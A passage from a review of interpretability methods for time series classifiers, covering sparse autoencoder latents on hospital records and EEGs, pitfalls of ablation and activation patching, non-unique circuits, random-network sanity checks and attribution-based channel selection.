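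One latent in the dictionary for predicting death combines rising creatinine and urea in the blood with falling urine output, which is the pattern of acute kidney injury. The odds of dying were about five times as high when it was active. Another combines normal blood pressure readings and is associated with much lower odds of death. But a latent for severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, also includes a type of insulin, possibly because many patients with acidosis are diabetic. And one for normal temperature gives weight to an antibiotic and a blood cell count that the records rarely contain, so in practice it depends on temperature alone.

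### The perturbation test depends on the replacement

To compare the latents with attribution maps, Yeo and colleagues converted the latents into a score for each measurement and ran perturbation tests. They preferred to replace a measurement with the same patient's closest measurement in time of the same variable, because this keeps the record realistic. They also tried deleting the measurements and replacing them with the variable's median.

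They tested five networks: a transformer that sorts values into bins, the same transformer with pretraining, and three published designs called HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS. In each cell below, the first number is the Temporal Island SAE's score and the second is the best score of any competing method. Higher scores are better.

| Network | Nearest value | Deletion | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with bins | 0.086, 0.063 | 0.197, 0.191 | 0.092, 0.100 |
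| Same, pretrained | 0.076, 0.054 | 0.071, 0.069 | 0.071, 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097, 0.062 | 0.118, 0.143 | 0.099, 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043, 0.037 | 0.074, 0.100 | 0.038, 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016, 0.071 | 0.067, 0.252 | 0.015, 0.106 |

With the preferred replacement, the new method won on four of the five networks, and its best competitor was always Temporal Saliency Rescaling. With deletion, the new method won narrowly on two networks, and with the median it won on one, by 0.001. The preferred replacement is reasonable, but the method's advantage over attribution depends on that choice.

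The method lost clearly on STraTS with every replacement. Yeo and colleagues explain that STraTS mixes information between variables, so the vector in a cell no longer belongs mainly to that cell's variable. The latents depend on this link, so anyone using the method on a new network would have to check for it first.

Removing the restriction to a few variables lowered the test score by between 58% and 75%. Removing the time windows and the grouping of variables by organ system made little difference to the score, but it made the latents less readable, and the share of a latent's weight that stayed within one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Training also includes a penalty for mixing organ systems. The researchers therefore partly imposed the latents' medical structure, so it doesn't show that the network itself organises its activations by organ.

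### What the clinicians rated

A language model named the latents from their main variables and from example patients. Four clinicians then rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and meaningful), and their averages ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. But they often disagreed about individual names, and agreement between pairs of raters (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance) was as low as 0.11. Some of the low ratings went to names that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a latent whose variables couldn't distinguish between kinds of shock.

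The clinicians saw the same variables and examples as the language model. Their ratings show that the names fit this evidence, but a name can fit perfectly even if the network does not use the latent.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether latents improve written explanations. A language model explained predictions for 50 patients, once from the top latents and once from the measurements that Integrated Gradients scored highest. A second language model chose the latent-based explanation as better for reasoning about clinical concepts in 33 cases and the Integrated Gradients one in 15, with two ties. For faithfulness, it chose the latent-based explanation in 15 cases and the Integrated Gradients one in 11, with 24 ties. The clinicians' majority votes also favored the latents on concepts and were nearly tied on faithfulness.

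Without the names, the latents no longer clearly beat Integrated Gradients. Much of their benefit therefore came from the names, which a language model had written. The researchers reasonably reply that only a dictionary shared between patients can ground such names in data. But they warn that a language model with medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any input.

### Features of the network or of the patients

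The Temporal Island SAE appears more reproducible than the dictionaries in *ECG-InterpBench*. When Yeo and colleagues retrained it with different seeds, 77% of matched latents shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% for random matches. However, two latents that share variables, such as creatinine and urine output, can still respond to different patients. The correlation between matched latents' activations across patients was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for random matches.

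Yeo and colleagues also matched the dictionaries of different networks. Between 78% and 88% of the matched latents again shared at least two main variables, but the correlation of their activity across patients was only 0.11 to 0.25. They conclude that the groups of variables come largely from the data. Creatinine and urea rise together in failing kidneys regardless of which network processes the record. A latent that combines them may therefore describe the patients correctly but reveal little about how one network differs from another.

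The dictionary carried over to later patients. The version for predicting death scored 0.149 on the perturbation test with MIMIC-III patients and 0.130, without retraining, with MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Both datasets come from the same hospital, so this doesn't show that the dictionary would work at other hospitals.

Ablation provides more direct evidence about the network. Yeo and colleagues set latents to zero in the selector's order of importance, rebuilt the activations from the rest and passed them to the network's final prediction step. After 26 removals, the predicted probability had moved by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when they removed latents in random order, so the selector's ranking was informative. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret because they compare each altered run with the original network, and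 so include movement from the imperfect reconstruction that would occur even if no latent were removed. The difference of 0.071 is more reliable because both orders include the same reconstruction.

### Two hundred latents in a forecasting model

Reconstruction error may also explain a strange result from forecasting. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra trained sparse autoencoders on the forecasting model Chronos and measured how removing latents changed the model's error. In the final layer of the encoder, removing any one of 200 latents raised the error by about 2.37, but removing all 200 together lowered it by 0.01.

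Taken at face value, the results imply that each latent is important but the full set is useless. This could happen if latents cancelled one another, so that removing one of a pair upset the balance and removing both restored it. But 200 latents with different meanings are very unlikely to be balanced so that each removal does nearly the same damage.

A simpler explanation is that the 2.37 comes mostly from the autoencoder. Let $E_0$ be the error of the untouched network, $E_r$ the error when the reconstruction replaces the activations with nothing removed, and $E_{-j}$ the error when latent $j$ is also missing. Then

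$$E_{-j} - E_0 = (E_r - E_0) + (E_{-j} - E_r)$$

The first part is the same for every latent. If it is about 2.37 and the second part is close to zero, every latent will seem equally important even if none matters.

This explains the single removals but not yet the joint one. If the joint removal also used the untouched network as its reference, it should show the same 2.37, unless removing the 200 latents happened to repair the damage. The two results fit together easily only if the joint removal used the reconstruction as its reference, so that −0.01 is the effect of the latents alone. This is an inference from the numbers, but if it is correct, the single removals are no evidence that each latent has a causal role, and the 200 latents together contribute almost nothing to the forecast.

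One more run would test the idea by replacing the activations with their reconstruction, removing nothing, and measuring the error. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by keeping the original activations and subtracting only the latent's contribution, which gives $x - z_j d_j$. The part of $x$ that the dictionary does not reconstruct then stays in the network, and any change in the error comes from the latent. The same subtraction would work for latent 15 in the speaker classifier, with the effect measured by the change in the speaker's class score.

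## Whether internal explanations are more reliable than attributions

Subtracting only a latent's own contribution removes one source of error from an ablation, but even an error-free ablation can support the wrong explanation. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models and tiny artificial networks, where researchers can check more than in an ECG classifier. A September 2026 study tests one of the problems directly on time series.

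### Many circuits for one network

Network A from the two-point example shows how one network can support two explanations. Suppose each measurement can only be 0 or 1. The output $|x_2 - x_1|$ is then 1 if exactly one measurement is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is XOR ("exclusive or"). One unit is active for (0, 1), the other is active for (1, 0), and the network adds their outputs. A researcher could describe this last step as "at least one unit is active" or as "exactly one unit is active". Both descriptions fit every input, because no input activates both units.

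A patch can distinguish between the two descriptions. If we run the network on (1, 0) and copy in the activation of the unit for rises from a run on (0, 1), both units are active and the output is 2. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, only "at least one" predicts this result correctly. But this combination of activations never occurs naturally.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such alternatives in networks trained to compute XOR. They wanted to know whether only one explanation passes the usual tests, a property they call identifiability. Their main example network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, which is small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

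One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its units compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, a circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 different sets of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

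The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. To test a match, researchers set a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have for a second input, and replace the matching activations in the network with those from a run on that input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network then give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

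As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the practical problem. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and a circuit only had to give the right answers for XOR's four combinations of inputs, with some noise added. A time series classifier has to handle far more varied inputs, which should rule out many candidates. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the counts. But a larger network contains more candidate circuits, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to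 disappear at scale should have to demonstrate it.

A circuit that can compute XOR on its own is also not necessarily the one the network relies on. Denoising tests for this kind of sufficiency, whereas noising tests for necessity. A stricter test would require that the parts outside the circuit not affect the output. Preferring the smallest circuit is a weaker remedy, and in these experiments it still left more than one candidate.

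Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits both correctly predict what a repair will do, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, as long as researchers state what the explanation is for. But researchers who take this position can no longer claim to have found *the* mechanism, which was supposed to be the advantage of internal explanations over attribution maps.

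### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Cirillo and colleagues give the usual rule for interpreting a patch: if the prediction changes, the patched activation is causally responsible for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this rule can fail when a patch changes the activations along one direction instead of replacing a whole component. If $h$ is the recipient's vector of activations, $h'$ is the donor's and $v$ is a direction of length 1, such a patch gives

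$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

Their example is a network with one input and three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, meaning its activation is always 0. Only the third passes the input to the output.

For a recipient with $x = 1$ and a donor with $x = 5$, patching along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's. An experimenter would conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output. But copying both units in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The patch along a single direction changed the output because the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, activated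 the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone (the right answer is "Mary"). The researchers used optimisation to find the direction in one MLP block that best reversed the answer. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference. Patching the entire block strengthened the preference by 8%, so the direction seemed to affect the answer more than the whole block containing it.

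Such directions are probably common, because the MLP block passes on its 3,072 activations as only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in these dimensions and patched again, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same check made little difference for a direction in the running sum that the residual connections carry, where the effect fell from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model now gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

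In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check also rejects the third unit of the small network, which both sides accept as the true route. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and putting it into the formula gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the formula calls for a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one restores the full 5. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the check can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the two roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix different components.

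The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The misleading direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running sum. Wu and colleagues got similar results (4% and 70%) and see the lower figure as a failure to find anything, not as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a partial shift can still matter. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may simply return the donor's answer, and that researchers should test it on other pairs.

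Kalnāre and colleagues copied the full output of a head at each time point, so their patches are less exposed to this problem. Removing a single latent of a sparse autoencoder changes the activations along only one direction, so anyone who ablates latent 15 in the speaker classifier should also check how much of that direction the later layers can use.

### Plausible latents without training

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps by randomising a network's parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later applied the same check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

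They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several randomised versions of each. In one version, every parameter matrix kept its average and spread but got new random values. They then trained autoencoders on the original and randomised networks and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. They scored each description by having the language model use it to judge whether the words marked in a text were those on which the latent was active.

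The scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller ones. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Heap and colleagues suggest that text consists of many distinct patterns that rarely occur together, and that a random network largely preserves them. An autoencoder can then recover patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

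Another measure did distinguish trained from randomised networks. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in randomised networks they still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also mention an earlier chess study in which trained networks gave considerably better latents than random ones. The result for language may therefore not carry over to ECGs.

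A latent for premature ventricular contractions could appear even in an ECG network that has never been trained, because a random filter still responds differently to wide and narrow heartbeats. To test this, an experimenter could randomise the network's parameters, train a new dictionary, and measure how well its best latent separates the same recordings. An AUROC close to the original 0.90 would mean that the latent describes the ECGs more than it describes the network.

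In a 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They set either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them to random values, froze those, and trained the rest. On activations from language models, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting properties from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the network's answers.

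One of their versions is only partly random, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful feature that was at right angles to its starting direction. The versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter comparison, though the autoencoder could still learn the half that was not fixed.

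Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns. When some patterns were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder, including the BatchTopK variant used in *CADENCE*, found only 7–9% of the patterns, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Their reconstructions still accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth kind, TopK, found 43% of the patterns. If ECG dictionaries behave the same way, they will be least reliable for rare waveforms.

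### Matching any algorithm to any network

An algorithm's variables need not correspond to separate units or directions in a network. Researchers can look for these variables with a mapping, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new coordinates. They replace some of the coordinates with values from another run, convert the result back into activations, and measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

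Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which is true of digitised recordings.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
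4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition is the important one. If every input produces different activations, the activations uniquely identify the input. A complex enough mapping can then compute the algorithm's variable from them and, after the patch, supply activations that produce the required output. Because the match comes from the mapping, it is not evidence of how the network computes its answer.

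The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings and scored them on held-out examples. With a non-linear mapping, randomly initialised Pythia models reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that solves the Mary-and-John task, although these models could not do the task.

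Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their IIA rose as the model learned the task. This is good evidence for restricting the mapping to linear ones, but the restriction assumes that the network stores its information linearly, and some networks appear not to. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, linear mappings failed to match the algorithm's variables in the third layer, while non-linear ones matched them in every layer. We can't tell from the IIA alone whether the third layer contained the variables or the non-linear mappings computed them.

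Powerful probes raise the same problem. Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, the result applies only to methods that meet its conditions. Patching a whole attention head uses no learned mapping, so the result doesn't undermine the patches in the speaker classifier.

### Removing the alpha band from EEGs

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers might call a latent an "alpha feature" if it changes when they filter the alpha band (8–12 Hz) out of the recording. To check that the latent doesn't respond to just any edit, they can compare this change with the effect of filtering out another band of equal width. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) show in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* that this comparison can mislead because the two edits may differ in size.

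They used three networks, three datasets and three depths (early, middle and late layers), which makes 27 combinations. CBraMod and REVE are general-purpose EEG networks. DINOv3 was trained on photographs, and they gave it each EEG as an image. The datasets came from experiments on imagined movement, mental arithmetic and imagined speech. For each combination, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 latents active at a time.

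The comparison edit, which they call the sham, removed the band from 30 to 34 Hz. Let $f_j$ be how often latent $j$ is active. Their measure is the average change in this frequency after removing alpha, divided by the average change after the sham:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_j \big|f_j^{\text{alpha}} - f_j^{\text{original}}\big|}{\operatorname{mean}_j \big|f_j^{\text{sham}} - f_j^{\text{original}}\big|}$$

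$R$ was above 1 in all 27 combinations, with an average of 7.33. Without further controls, this is not enough to show that the dictionaries are especially sensitive to alpha. EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the recordings 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as the sham did, depending on the dataset.

Cao and colleagues then made the edits equal in size for every recording. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the edited version, the size of an edit is essentially

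$$D = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

They kept the smaller edit and weakened the larger one by blending its result with the original. For example, if removing alpha gives $D = 0.36$ and the sham gives $D = 0.01$, applying one sixth of the alpha edit ($\sqrt{0.01/0.36}$) reduces its $D$ to 0.01.

After matching, the average $R$ fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and only 19 of the 27 combinations stayed above 1. REVE averaged 1.81 and was above 1 in all nine of its combinations, while CBraMod averaged 1.41 and DINOv3 averaged 1.02. The overall average of 1.42 gives extra weight to combinations in which the sham had little effect. Dividing the average alpha response by the average sham response gives only 1.17.

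One could instead leave the edits unchanged and divide each response by the size of its edit, but the result depends on how one measures size. Dividing by the change in the signal gives an average $R$ of 1.32, while dividing by the energy removed gives 0.28, which would suggest that the latents respond more strongly to the sham. The two results probably differ because energy grows with the square of the change. If an edit eight times as large produces eight times the response, the first method gives a ratio of 1 and the second gives about one eighth.

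Cao and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation sensitivity | Latents change when someone edits the input | Established |
| Intervention specificity | They change more for this edit than for a range of other edits of the same size | Not established, because the study matched only one other band |
| Semantic interpretation | A particular latent represents alpha | Not established, because $R$ averages over all latents |

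In the matched comparison, the dictionaries respond somewhat more on average to alpha than to the one other band, a result that lies between the first two claims. Testing several more bands at matched sizes could show whether the response is specific to alpha.

To test the semantic claim, Cao and colleagues selected latents that had responded strongly to alpha removal in a separate, unmatched test, and compared their activity with the share of alpha in unedited recordings. The average correlation was −0.073, so these latents are not simple alpha detectors. The average absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other equally active latents, and it was higher for the selected latents in all 27 combinations. The selected latents are therefore related to alpha, but activity rises with alpha in some and falls in others.

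The study has limitations. One dataset had only two people in its test set, another had only four, and most combinations used a single autoencoder. Because each autoencoder always activates 32 latents, one latent can switch off merely because another's activation has risen above its own. Matching also limited the typical alpha edit to between 12% and 36% of full strength, depending on the dataset, so the test would miss a reaction that occurs only when alpha is almost gone.

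### Parallel weaknesses and a test that needs both

Attribution has the same problem with unequal edits, as in the wrist-sensor test by Kechris and colleagues. Most of the other problems have counterparts too:

| Problem | Attribution maps | Internal explanations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of reference | Baseline | Donor input | Repeat with several baselines or donors |
| Unnatural conditions | Inputs unlike the training data | Combinations of activations that no input produces | Use realistic replacements, and compare a patched direction with the whole component |
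| Competing answers | Maps that disagree | Circuits that all pass the test | Find an edit for which they predict different outputs |
| No dependence on training | Maps that survive randomised parameters | Plausible latents from random networks | Repeat on a randomised network |
| Unequal edits | Deleting more of the signal in one condition | Comparing latents after edits of different sizes | Match the sizes before measuring |
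| Too much freedom | Picking the transform with the best score | Mappings that compute the answer themselves | Limit the choice in advance and test on new data |

The controls are not equally useful for attributions and internal explanations. A realistic replacement is easier to find for an input, because people can judge whether an edited ECG could be real but cannot judge a vector of 768 activations by eye. Patching from several donors would show whether a patch merely imports the donor's class, as may have happened in the speaker classifier, whereas computing attributions against several baselines may just produce several different maps. Sparse autoencoders also need a second training run as a control, because individual ECG latents often failed to reappear when training was repeated.

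Internal explanations are therefore not more reliable by default. They also contain more claims than an attribution map, and each claim needs its own evidence. But access to the network lets researchers test an explanation by combining an edit to the input with an edit to a component, which they cannot do with inputs and outputs alone.

Suppose someone claims that a classifier measures the length of a level shift by its edges, and that a certain unit detects them. Moving an edge should change the class score, and ablating the unit should shrink or eliminate that change. Changing the background should have the same effect with or without the unit. An experimenter without internal access could show that the edges matter, but not that this unit detects them. The test can miss an edge-detecting unit if a second unit also detects them, so the experimenter should ablate the unit together with likely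 substitutes before rejecting the claim.

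## When looking inside is worth the cost

To combine edits to a recording with edits to a component, someone needs access to the network's parameters and has to design and run the experiments. Many users have questions that need neither, such as which part of a recording mattered, what change would alter the result, whether the classifier relies on a recording artefact, or why it fails on a particular group of cases.

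### Which part of the recording mattered

This question is about inputs, so an attribution map is enough, and the evidence favours maps of whole segments over maps of single measurements. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) tested both kinds of map in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*. Their synthetic series had eight channels and 500 time points, and the class depended on two channels during 100 consecutive time points. They first computed a Shapley value for each of the 4,000 measurements, then divided every channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal blocks and scored the blocks.

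For ConvTran, a transformer, scoring blocks instead of single measurements raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.194 to an average of 0.457, compared with 0.052 for random scores. It also cut the computing time from 6.3 hours to about seven minutes. Blocks suit data like these, where the informative stretch is long, but 0.457 is still far from a perfect 1. A block-level map can show roughly which stretch mattered, but its finer detail is not very reliable.

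### What change would alter the result

Attribution scores are a poor guide to how changing a series would change the classifier's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a complete and linear attribution method can give a measurement the same score whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the output. A counterfactual, an altered series that the classifier assigns to another class, shows the effect of a change directly.

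Suppose the two-point classifier reports "change" whenever $|x_2 - x_1|$ is above 1. For the series (1, 3), the closest series without a change is (1.5, 2.5), at a Euclidean distance of 0.71. If only one measurement may be altered, it has to move by 1, giving (2, 3) or (1, 2). The smallest alteration therefore depends on whether it is measured by distance or by the number of measurements altered.

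An altered series must also remain believable. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, notes that a change at one moment should fit what follows, and correlated channels should change together. The method in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) pulls the altered series towards real examples of the other class, using a distance that allows for stretching in time. In *Counterfactual eXplainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2026) look for the most important segments and alter those. On seven datasets, their counterfactuals moved the classifier to the new class with at least 10% more confidence than those of earlier methods.

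*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) lists the usual measures for counterfactuals: how often the class changes, how close the altered series is to the original, and how unusual it is compared with the training data. A counterfactual's central claim is that the class changes, and anyone can check this by running the classifier once on the altered series. It is harder to show that no smaller change would work. A counterfactual ECG also describes only the classifier, so it does not show a doctor how to treat the patient.

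### Artefacts and failing groups

If someone already suspects an artefact, the easiest test is to add it to clean recordings, remove it from affected ones and compare the class scores. If nobody suspects a particular artefact, attribution maps can help find one. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to recordings of spoken zeros, and their frequency maps highlighted the band containing the noise. A dictionary of latents could also help find candidates, but someone would still have to edit the input to confirm that the artefact affects the output.

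To find out why a classifier fails on a group of cases, an engineer can look for properties that distinguish the group's recordings from the others, then edit those properties one at a time. Similar edits to hospital records showed that networks predicting kidney injury were sensitive to the time of day.

The case for internal explanations is strongest when this approach does not work, either because the failing cases share no obvious property or because the fault lies in an input the network needs. Even then, the time series evidence does not yet support using them. In the speaker classifier, two of the attention heads that corrected one error made another slightly worse.

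### Choosing channels with attribution maps

Attribution also has practical results to show, in choosing which data to keep. In the same 2024 study, Serramazza and colleagues used recordings of 56 people doing a military press, a weightlifting exercise. Video software had tracked 25 body parts, which gave 50 channels, and the classifier had to recognise normal form or one of three errors. The researchers explained ConvTran with Shapley values and with occlusion, averaged the scores over all series and time points, and kept the eight highest-scored channels. Both methods picked the same eight. Five classifiers retrained on different selections reached these accuracies:

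| Channels kept | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |
| 8 chosen by attribution | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 8 chosen by experts | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| 14 chosen by comparing class averages | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.808 | 0.791 | 0.836 |

Dropping 42 channels made little difference to ConvTran and MiniRocket but helped ResNet and its variant dResNet a great deal. These results are the best of five training runs. The table has no row for eight randomly chosen channels, so some of the gain for the two ResNets may come simply from having fewer channels.

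### Shrinking the training data

The same three researchers later applied the idea to larger datasets in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026). Their procedure, drXAI, first trains a fast classifier called Hydra and computes attribution maps for a sample of the training data, with at most 50 or 100 recordings per class. It averages the maps into one score per channel or, for single-channel series, one score for each of 20 stretches of time. It does this once with signed scores and once with absolute values, then ranks the channels or stretches by each set of scores. It cuts each ranking where the scores level off and keeps only the channels or stretches that remain in both. Slower classifiers then train on the reduced data.

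A synthetic test with 20 informative and 20 irrelevant channels showed how much the baseline matters. With the average of the class averages as baseline, occlusion selected 19 informative channels and no irrelevant ones. With a baseline of zero, it selected only four.

On four real multichannel datasets, the versions of drXAI discarded between 80% and 89% of the channels on average. Mean accuracy over three classifiers was between 0.665 and 0.692, compared with 0.665 on the full data. Comparing class averages, which needs no attribution, gave a slightly higher accuracy of 0.697 but discarded only 65% of the channels.

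For single-channel series, the best version tested by Serramazza and colleagues used occlusion and discarded 80% of the time points on average. They describe its accuracy as comparable to that on the full data, but in the 14 cases where a classifier could also train on the full data, accuracy rose slightly in seven and fell in seven, four times by more than ten percentage points. The accuracy of a combination of MultiRocket and Hydra fell from 0.885 to 0.771 on mosquito recordings and from 0.817 to 0.683 on city sounds.

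For ConvTran on the mosquito recordings, the whole procedure took 13 minutes instead of 279, and accuracy rose from 0.703 to 0.726. On the city sounds, ConvTran ran out of memory with the full data. The reduction let it train, but its accuracy was only 0.499, far below what MultiRocket and Hydra achieved on the full recordings.

These studies show that maps averaged over many recordings can identify useful data. They are weaker evidence about whether a single map is faithful, because averaging cancels some errors and the maps explain the original classifier, not the retrained one.

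### Classifiers without trained layers

ROCKET, Hydra and MultiRocket have little inside to explain, because training never changes their filters. *HYDRA* (2022) describes ROCKET as sliding 10,000 random filters along a series and training only a linear classifier on the results. Hydra puts random filters into groups and counts which filter in each group matches best at each time point. MultiRocket (Tan, Dempster and colleagues, 2021) applies filters with weights fixed in advance to both the series and the differences between neighbouring values, then summarises each result in four ways, producing about 50,000 features.

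These methods compete with deep networks. *Bake off redux* (2023) ranked MultiRocket combined with Hydra first among convolution-based classifiers, though *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) found no significant differences among such classifiers on 25 datasets. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) reported a mean accuracy of 0.754 for ROCKET and 0.752 for Hydra on 24 datasets, compared with 0.731 for the best of seven pretrained networks. The networks were at some disadvantage, because the researchers did not fine-tune them and averaged their results over four simple classifiers.

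Hydra and MultiRocket have no learned layers in which to look for a mechanism, only a linear classifier on top of arbitrary filters. A researcher could use the classifier's weights to calculate exactly what each feature adds to the class score, but tens of thousands of these weights would explain little. Gradient methods do not work on either model, so a hospital that wants to compare one of them with a transformer on equal terms needs occlusion, Shapley values or another method that uses only inputs and outputs.

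Even in deep networks, training may contribute less than expected. When Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim replaced all the learned parameters of the seven pretrained networks with random ones and trained the same simple classifiers on their outputs, accuracy fell by only 2.58 percentage points on average. Anyone explaining such a network's components should therefore check whether a random copy yields a similar explanation, as Heap and colleagues did for language models.

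### Repair, auditing and their costs

The practical case for internal explanations rests mainly on two proposals. Kalnāre and colleagues suggest repairing errors by patching important components while a classifier is in use, though their method works only if the correct answer is already known. The other proposal is to audit classifiers that use ECGs to decide which patients a doctor should see first. An auditor could find a component that responds to electrical hum from the recorder, remove its contribution and see whether any patient's priority changes. The auditor could also examine units that no available recording activates and that tests on those recordings would therefore miss.

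No published study appears to have demonstrated either use on a deployed time series classifier. Kalnāre and colleagues worked on a small research network, and Duan and colleagues intervened on predictors they had added to an ECG network. The attribution studies also used benchmark data, but an engineer can measure the benefit of a smaller dataset immediately.

Looking inside a network also requires access to its parameters and activations. A hospital that buys a classifier may receive only its outputs, and then it cannot use patching. With access, patching a small network takes little computation. Training a dictionary takes more, especially if a careful study repeats the training from another random start and on a randomised network.

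People's time is probably the larger expense. Someone has to choose pairs of recordings, design controls and interpret the results, and Kalnāre and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of manual work. For ECGs, the work requires knowing both transformers and cardiology, and even clinicians often disagreed about what to name individual latents.

### Building named concepts into the network

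Researchers can avoid some of this work by giving a network's parts a meaning in advance. A concept bottleneck is a layer that the network's information must pass through and whose parts represent named concepts. van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026), in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, built one into Autoformer, a forecasting transformer. They assigned one part of a layer to represent a simple linear model's forecast and another to represent the hour of the day, and left a third free. They also removed the residual connection around the bottleneck so that information could not bypass it.

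During training, each named part must come to resemble its concept. If $X$ holds the part's activations and $Y$ the concept's values for the same time steps, the measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 0 for completely dissimilar representations and 1 for representations that are identical apart from rotation and scale. With $c$ concepts, training minimises

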